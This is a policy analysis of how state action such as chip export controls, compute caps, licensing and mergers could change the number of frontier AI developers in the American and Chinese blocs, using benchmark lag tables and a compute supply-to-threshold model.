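# How government action could change the number of frontier AI developers

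## How many frontier developers there are, and what a state can change

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models close to the best in the world. Only a handful of companies do this, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. The number depends mostly on money, chips and skill, but governments can change it too. They can take over companies, merge them, refuse them permission to train models, cut off their supply of chips, fund new developers, or limit how far the leading developers may advance.

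The number of frontier developers affects how much power the owners of the leading systems hold and how hard developers race, since a close rival gives a developer reason to release early and test less. It also determines how many separately trained systems exist, and so whether a hidden flaw from one training process would affect one of several systems or the only one.

A frontier developer is one whose best model trails the best model anywhere by less than a stated number of months. This gap is the developer's lag. A frontier developer must also have its own lineage, which is a line of models that it trains from its own base model. Any company can take an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run and adapt it), train it further and sell the result. That does not give the company a lineage, so companies that only adapt open-weight models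 do not add to the number of frontier developers.

States that share technology and security policy form a bloc. Two blocs matter here: the United States with its allies, and China. Counting developers by bloc avoids some questions about their nationality. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind under the United Kingdom in one table and under the United States in another, but DeepMind belongs to the American bloc either way.

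The number of frontier developers matters most when AI becomes transformative, meaning able to do most of the work of advancing science and the economy, including AI research. Forecasts of when that will happen differ by decades, so today's count is only a starting point.

### The count in late 2026

At the end of October 2026, three American companies shared the lead. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which ranks models on an index of general ability, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 59, 58 and 57. Meta followed at 50 and Moonshot, the highest-scoring Chinese developer, at 46. xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) was eleven points below Moonshot at 35, followed by Alibaba at 34 and DeepSeek and Z.ai at 32. Xiaomi and several other Chinese companies scored slightly lower. Mistral of France, the best developer outside the United States and China, scored 26.

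A strict count therefore gives three frontier developers in the American bloc and none in China. A looser count, with the cutoff at the gap below Moonshot, gives four in the American bloc and one in China. Meta's place in the looser count is a little doubtful, because the leaderboard shows no price or speed for its model that scored 50, and the version with a listed price scored 43.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Differences in score do not convert neatly into months, but release dates give a lower bound on how far behind a developer is. OpenAI scored 57 with a model released on 3 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so every developer below 57 at the end of October was at least eight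 weeks behind. All three leaders have since released new models. In mid-November Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and reported a small gain for Google, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Epoch's separate index.

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is the better tool for measuring lag. Epoch AI fits a single score to each model from its results on many benchmarks, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's calculation. That is a little over a point a month, so a developer four months behind the leader should be about five points below it. Applied to the best scores in Epoch AI's table of models released up to mid-June 2026, the conversion gives these lags:

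| Developer | Bloc | Best ECI score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | US | 161.0 | 0.3 | under 1 |
| Google | US | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Meta | US | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Alibaba | China | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | China | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | China | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | China | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| xAI | US | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 |

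A lag limit of four months gives two frontier developers, both American, and a limit of six months gives four, all American. At nine months there are at least seven, three of them Chinese, and at twelve months at least nine, with five in the American bloc and four in China. Whether China had any frontier developer in June 2026 depends on whether the limit is six months or seven. Comparing dates directly gives a similar lag. Alibaba's model scored 153.2 in May 2026, six months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4.

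These numbers are uncertain. Epoch's range for Google's best model in that table runs from 152.5 to 163.0 and its range for OpenAI's from 158.4 to 170.3, so the two overlap. A company can also drop out of a strict count simply because its next model is not ready yet. Google's June score came from a model it had released in February, and by October Google led the other index. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A four-month limit is barely longer than that and would exclude a company for missing one turn in the lead. Six to nine months seems more sensible for most purposes.

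A company's rank also depends on the test. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, used ratings from people who vote between models' answers, and found four companies within 25 rating points of each other in March 2026: Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. xAI ranked second in those ratings but ninth on Epoch's index three months later. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers above 50 on its index, up from two in early June, and Moonshot was three points behind the leader. By late October the gap was thirteen points, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so it is hard to know how far Moonshot fell behind.

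The rate of 14 points a year may be out of date. METR, an independent evaluator, examined progress inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary of the findings by Globaia, a website that charts AI data, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025, on the company's own version of the index, and have gained about 29 a year since. At that rate, four months of progress is nearly ten points, and six companies in the June table would pass a four-month limit instead of two. However, this is one company's record, and the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. At 1.4 times, Google would pass the four-month limit and Meta would be right at it. Faster progress at the top also widens the gap in points unless the followers speed up too.

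Open-weight models trail the frontier by more than the leading closed models do. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's June table, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was about seven months behind. At the end of October, the highest open-weight score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was DeepSeek's 32, which was 27 points behind the leader. Moonshot scored 46, but with a closed model. The true gap may be wider, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight models are more heavily tuned to benchmarks. A newcomer that builds on someone else's published weights therefore starts well behind the frontier and still has no lineage of its own.

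### How many developers a bloc has room for

Training and running models takes compute, or computing power, and the usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps in it. Suppose that the developers in a bloc together hold an amount of compute S, and that each needs at least T to stay within the stated lag. T is the entry threshold. The number of frontier developers N then has a ceiling:

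N ≤ S / T

Suppose S/T is 6 today. If the supply S grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and the threshold T grows by a factor of 5, the ceiling after one year is 6 × 2.5 / 5 = 3. After two years it is 1.5, which leaves room for one developer. The ceiling falls because the threshold grows faster than the supply, even if no developer goes bankrupt and no government acts.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The fivefold growth in T has some support, since Globaia, using Epoch's data, reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The same site gives a doubling time of nine months, which would mean growth of only 2.5 times a year, but its total of more than 10,000-fold growth since 2020 fits the faster rate much better. The growth in S is an assumption. If S also grew fivefold, the ceiling would stay at six.

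The trend in the example also cannot continue indefinitely. After a third year the formula gives 0.75 developers, which is impossible for the bloc that contains the leader. T depends on what the leader spends, and the leader cannot spend more than S. Eventually the leader's spending growth must slow to the growth rate of the whole supply, or the leader will be using all of it.

T also depends on how far behind the leader a developer may be. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, a developer twelve months behind needs 20 percent of the compute the leader uses now, one six months behind needs 45 percent, and one four months behind needs 58 percent. Relaxing the limit from six months to twelve more than doubles the room for frontier developers.

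The formula gives the number of developers that could stay at the frontier if compute were divided evenly among them, but it isn't. With 60 units of compute and a threshold of 10, six developers with 10 units each would all qualify, but if one had 40 units and the other five had 4 each, only the first would.

It also assumes that a given amount of compute always produces the same capability. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, roughly matches the score of GPT-5, from August 2025, with about a seventh of the estimated training compute. xAI's Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 with more than seven times GPT-5's estimated compute. Epoch marks its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but differences this large are unlikely to be entirely due to error. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. They lower T only if followers adopt them faster than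 the leader finds new ones, because the leader's next model also benefits from them.

S/T also leaves out capital, talent and permission. A company with plenty of chips can still run out of money or lose its researchers, and a state can forbid it to train. S/T is best read as an upper limit, because other factors may make the real number lower.

### Where state action enters

A government can change the number of frontier developers mainly by changing one of the two quantities, changing how developers share compute, or adding or removing developers directly.

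| What the state changes | Examples | Effect on the number |
|---|---|---|
| S, the bloc's compute | Chip export controls; public data centres | Less compute leaves room for fewer, more compute for more |
| T, the entry threshold | A compute cap on the leaders | A lower threshold leaves room for more |
| Shares of compute | Chips, capital or contracts for a national champion | Up if it lifts a company over the threshold, down if it starves others |
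| Permission to enter | Licensing; blacklisting | Down, or no change if everyone qualifies |
| A new developer | Public money for a national company or laboratory | Up by one, if the newcomer reaches the threshold |
| Existing developers | A forced merger into a centralized project | Usually down |

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much compute one training run can use or one developer can hold. Licensing means requiring government permission to train or release certain models. A national champion is a company that the state favours with contracts, capital, chips or diplomatic support. Immigration rules are not in the table because they affect talent, which is not in the formula.

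Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a developer with or without the owners' consent, does not by itself change the number of frontier developers. If a government bought Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI operations and ran them separately, there would still be three lineages, but with one owner. The same is true of soft nationalization, where the state gains control step by step through rules, contracts and emergency powers while ownership stays private. The number falls when the government combines developers into a centralized project, a single organisation that alone trains new frontier base models for a country or bloc.

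A merger can also increase the number of frontier developers. Two companies with 6 units of compute each both miss a threshold of 10, but together they clear it. The same reasoning supports pooling the efforts of several middle-sized countries. If a state funds a new developer without adding new chips, that developer draws on the same S as everyone else, and in a bloc that is already full it can only take an incumbent's place.

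S and T also differ in their reach. Each bloc has its own S, so a government can cut a rival's supply without cutting its own. Both blocs share the threshold T, because lag is measured from the best model in the world. If American companies hold the lead and Washington caps their training runs, T falls in China as well as in the United States, which makes room for more frontier developers in both countries.

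## Chip export controls and the number of Chinese developers

Chip export controls are the clearest case of one government reducing another bloc's S, its total supply of compute. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the memory and machinery China needs to make its own. People disagree about how this affects the number of Chinese developers. Some think scarce chips leave room for only a few companies. Others think scarcity helps newcomers that get more out of each chip, allowing many companies to survive.

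### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It mainly uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some slower chips also need a licence if their performance per unit of chip area is high enough.

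AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added HBM to the export controls and tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment. The equipment limits keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of Chinese factories.

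The seller, not the Chinese buyer, applies for the licence. Sellers outside the United States must apply as well, because BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia. BIS reviews applications either case by case or with a presumption of denial, which usually leads to refusal.

The US can also restrict exports to a specific company by adding it to the Entity List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company anything that US export rules cover, even ordinary goods. In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, the developer now known as Z.ai, saying its research helped to modernise China's military, a claim Zhipu rejected. Listing a Chinese developer mostly changes how compute is divided among Chinese developers, since the chips it can't buy may go to another.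 In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but that November it suspended the extension for a year (BIS, 2025). The Pentagon keeps a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, which doesn't ban exports to them.

Chinese developers have still found ways to use chips they could not buy directly, including smuggling and buying through subsidiaries abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Sales to Chinese developers' foreign subsidiaries have required licences since November 2023, but exporters became unsure whether licences were still required after BIS stopped enforcing some newer rules in 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes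 guidance from May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied.

The largest gap in the export controls was that, until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips in a foreign data centre and train a model there (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

### How the rules changed

The first rule, of October 2022, restricted a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were just as fast but had slower links. A year later BIS dropped the test for link speed, so the rule covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 and a lot of memory bandwidth, which made it weak for training large models but good for running them.

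In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and new controls on some model weights. Exporters had to comply with most of it by 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That May, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

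Policy on the H20 changed direction twice in 2025. In April the administration required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, as The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reports.

In December President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has more and faster memory. The Federal Register (2026) sets out the terms. BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller can ship no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, must show that the exports will not delay American orders, and must have an independent American laboratory test each shipment.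 The government also collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to congressional committee figures reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips it requested, and Baidu for all 43,000. Alibaba received permission for only 75,000 of roughly 950,000, or about 8 percent, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Alibaba had the highest score of any Chinese company on Epoch's index in June. Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news summary and a weaker source, adds that BIS refused ByteDance and Alibaba another 1.1 million chips for data centres in Southeast Asia.

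Beijing then blocked most of the chip purchases that Washington had approved. In January 2026 Chinese officials told some companies that they would permit H200 purchases only in special circumstances such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). By May, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. Beijing held back the purchases because it wanted to create demand for Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that pass through the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial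 Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Two days later a new BIS rule closed much of the rental gap. Exporters now need a licence for any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. In 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The limit is therefore far too low for frontier training, but it allows Chinese companies to run experiments and serve some customers.

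The rule counts data centres that operate as a single pool together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting chips between buildings. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will review these applications case by case, so how much rented compute Chinese developers lose depends on how many it approves.

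### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post that uses Epoch's data, puts total sales since 2022 at 20 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same processing performance on paper). China's share would be about 2 million. Google alone holds about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

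Huawei is China's main domestic source of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the year.

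Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory in place of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and about a third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic and argues that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they made nothing else on their advanced lines. But these dies only do the calculations, and developers can't train models on them without memory.

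Rented compute is the least certain quantity. The blog post estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through the cloud. The low figure would add a third to China's 2 million, and the high figure would make the total more than five times as large. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates don't narrow this range because they include only hardware that physically enters China.

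### Does scarcity mean fewer developers?

S/T, the supply of compute divided by the entry threshold, gives a rough test. OpenAI's compute can stand in for the leader's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts it at 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, a growth of 4.4 times. A developer that may trail by twelve months needs what OpenAI had a year earlier, or 386,000. At nine months it needs 1.7 million divided by 4.4^0.75, which is about 560,000. If S is 2 million, the results for China are:

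| Lag allowed | Threshold T (H100-equivalents) | S/T | Chinese developers within that lag, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 810,000 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 9 months | 560,000 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 12 months | 386,000 | 5.2 | 4 |

The actual numbers stay below the ceilings and rise with them, but this is partly luck. S includes chips that ByteDance and Tencent use to recommend videos and place advertisements. T includes the chips that OpenAI uses to serve around a billion people, which were roughly half of its total in 2025. Moonshot and DeepSeek almost certainly have far fewer than 386,000 H100-equivalents each, so they must be using less than the formula requires. Rented compute could also raise the twelve-month ceiling from 5 to anywhere between 7 and 28.

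The same calculation implies a sharp fall during 2026. By the end of the year, a developer twelve months behind needs 1.7 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI's 2025 total. If China adds Huawei's 880,000 and little else, its stock S is 2.9 million and S/T is 1.7. If every H200 and AMD chip that BIS approved were also delivered, S/T would still be only 2.2. With little beyond Huawei's chips, China's stock grows by less than half, whereas Epoch AI finds that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

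This supports the view that scarcity leaves room for fewer developers, but China would end up with one or two strong ones only if someone gathered the chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* observes that China's compute is spread across many developers, which makes large training runs harder. If five developers shared 2.9 million H100-equivalents evenly, each would have 580,000, and none would reach 1.7 million. If the chips stay spread out, China could have no frontier developers at all, unless Beijing directs the chips to a few developers.

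The opposite view needs an extra term in the formula. Suppose that a developer has compute c and gets e times as much capability from each unit as the leader does. It then stays within the lag if:

e × c ≥ T

Export controls reduce the chips available to Chinese developers (c). They leave the number of developers unchanged only if they also raise developers' efficiency (e) enough to keep e × c from falling. For example, if a developer loses half its chips and becomes 50 percent more efficient, e × c still falls by a quarter.

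DeepSeek's V4 Pro needed far less training compute than GPT-5 to reach a similar score. This is some evidence of high efficiency in China, though V4 Pro came later and could draw on better methods. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also publish their methods and weights, so one company's efficiency gains can help the others. This sharing makes it easier to stay a few months behind the frontier but helps less with reaching it, since American developers can use the same methods.

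### Which developers entered and left

Many of China's developers started after the controls began. DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI were all founded in 2023. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, released the first of its MiMo language models in April 2025. Two of the 2023 start-ups have since stopped competing to build large base models. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, said in early 2025 that his company would leave the largest models to bigger firms. Baichuan turned to medicine, and its medical model of August 2025 is built on Alibaba's Qwen rather than on a Baichuan model.

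It's hard to attribute either exit to the chip controls, because both companies also faced a price war and free models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the United States, Inflection and Adept stopped competing at the frontier in 2024 without facing any export controls. The Chinese entries are similarly weak evidence that scarcity helps, because new AI companies appeared everywhere in 2023 after the success of ChatGPT. Still, four years of controls have not reduced China to one or two developers.

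Several of these developers describe compute as a serious constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the chip embargo was. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to less training compute. Moonshot's staff said in an online Q&A in November 2025 that they had fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said at an event in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American labs could devote huge amounts to research. At the same event, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening.

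These people have reasons to stress the shortage, since it helps them excuse a weaker model and ask for more chips. But they also have reason to play it down, to reassure investors and customers, and their accounts agree with the supply figures.

### How far behind the controls have left China

Chinese developers' lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks shrank, at least until the middle of 2026, whereas it should have grown if the controls were pushing them steadily further behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and found them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025.

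AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. In one 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it came out.

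Zhipu had been on the Entity List for almost a year and a half when it released GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model that AISI tested. The listing did not stop Zhipu from competing. It may still have slowed the company down, and there is no way to know how good the model would have been with more chips.

AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities and notes that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later test suggests that matching it will take a while. AISI and its American counterpart found Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that a possible reason for the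 gap is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves compute but may not pass on the hardest skills.

### Countries outside the two blocs

The controls also affect whether a frontier developer can arise outside the American and Chinese blocs. Chip exports to about 40 countries already needed licences before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In these five countries, chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian developer needs one. Much of the compute in such countries will belong to American companies and add to the American bloc's S.

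The Gulf states have the money to fund a frontier developer, so the licence matters more for them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. On Epoch's figures, Nvidia's current chips average about four H100-equivalents, so each allowance is worth about 140,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over a third of what OpenAI had in 2024, and less than a tenth of what a developer twelve months behind needs at the end of 2026. The November rule also requires a licence for the Emirates unless only preapproved entities take part, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

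The AI diffusion rule would have been stricter. It would have limited most countries outside a group of close allies to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with larger amounts allowed only for approved data-centre operators. Under either system, a new developer in the Gulf could reach the frontier only if the US government allowed it. The alternative is Chinese chips, but Huawei makes too few to meet demand in China.

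### A longer lead or a faster Chinese chip industry

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it calls very generous. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's computing output would equal 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei can increase production.

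Critics reply that the controls are building up the industry that will replace Nvidia in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument for years, and said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. Bernstein analysts expect Nvidia's share of that market to drop from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Forkast reports that Bernstein also projects that Chinese companies will supply 55 percent of their home market by 2027, up from 17 percent in 2023, and will be able to meet all of its demand by 2028.

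Both sets of figures could be right, because Huawei can take most of the Chinese market while China's total compute falls further behind America's. The number of frontier developers depends on total compute, and the critics' evidence on that is weaker. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Huawei about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

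The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that selling China more American chips would not change Beijing's behavior, because China will create demand for Huawei in any case. Washington offered China the H200 and Beijing turned most of the chips away, which fits this argument well. China's push for its own chips also predates the controls, since its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015. Critics can fairly answer that much of Beijing's distrust in 2026 comes from the previous four years, when American policy on what China could buy kept changing.

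The critics' argument is much weaker against the controls on equipment and memory. Selling chips to China takes customers away from Huawei, but selling lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory would help Huawei make more chips. A government that wanted to slow Chinese self-sufficiency could therefore allow chip sales while restricting exports of equipment and memory. The H200 policy was roughly an attempt to do this.

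How export controls affect the number of Chinese developers depends on when transformative AI arrives. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so the controls should keep S/T in China low until then. After that, China's chip industry could raise S if it no longer needs foreign memory or chipmaking machines, and American export rules would do little to stop it.

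## Caps on training compute

A compute cap lowers the entry threshold, whereas export controls cut a rival bloc's supply of compute. The leader eventually has to stop at the limit, and followers can catch up without public funding. No government has adopted a cap. Proponents mostly want to slow AI down and rarely discuss how a cap would affect the number of developers.

### What a cap can limit

The simplest cap limits the compute used in any single training run. For example, a rule could ban training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Such a cap is stricter than the compute thresholds in existing laws, which only trigger duties such as testing or reporting.

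If a cap limits the compute used to train each model, a developer with many chips still has an advantage, because it can train several models at the limit and keep the best one. A cap on all the compute a developer holds would remove that advantage. It would also force a company over the limit to sell or rent out chips, which its rivals could use.

A government could instead limit how fast training runs grow, but this could leave followers further behind. Suppose the leader trains with five times as much compute as a follower, and both increase their compute fivefold each year, so the follower is 12 months behind. If the government then limits everyone to doubling each year, the leader still has five times as much compute, but the follower now needs 28 months to reach the leader's current level. A limit on growth helps the follower only if it slows the leader alone. If the leader's compute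 doubles each year while the follower's still grows fivefold, the follower catches up in 21 months.

### Who has proposed a cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban AI systems trained above an agreed amount of compute. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies more on licences. It would let national regulators shut down training runs and permanently revoke a developer's licence.

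The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), proposes that the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an international agency to agree on limits on compute. The limits would be legally binding in each member country, and the agency could lower them as algorithms improve. Countries that stayed out would lose access to high-end chips. Aguirre also calls for a limit on how fast an AI system can run after training, because a model can solve harder problems with more compute.

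The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has published the most detailed draft of a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the compute that the cap would allow, and GPT-4 about twenty times. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which could last for decades.

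The best-known calls of 2026 don't propose a ceiling in FLOP. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and points out that the employees asked for preparation, not a slowdown now.

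Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI's growing role in building its successors has sped up progress so much that developers must slow down. He proposes three steps:

- Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
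- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's CEO asks for legislation that includes a speed limit, but he calls a pause in training "both infeasible and undesirable". A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself and has delayed the start of its next large training run from November to January.

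### How a cap closes the gap

Suppose the leader trains its models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 1 × 10^26, both increase their training compute fivefold a year, and every country enforces a cap of 10^27 FLOP per run. The leader needs to double its compute to reach the cap, which takes ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The follower needs ten times its current compute, which takes ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

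| Months from now | Leader's run (FLOP) | Follower's run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 |
| 11 | 1 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 2.2 |
| 17 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 |

The cap has no effect for the first five months. The follower then catches up over the next year, after which the two developers' training runs are equal in size. Without the cap, the leader would be training with 5 × 10^27 FLOP by that point, still five times as much as the follower. A third developer that starts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and grows at the same rate would reach the cap a year after the follower.

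How many others could get there depends partly on the price. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second in training, so a run of 10^27 FLOP takes:

10^27 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds ≈ 690 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $1.4 billion. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 chips.

Newer chips can make the run cheaper. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second on eight-bit numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that developers achieve half of the peak. At that rate, the run takes about 120 million chip-hours, which would cost about $500 million at $4 an hour and $1 billion at $8. The saving therefore depends largely on whether the developer can get a good long-term contract.

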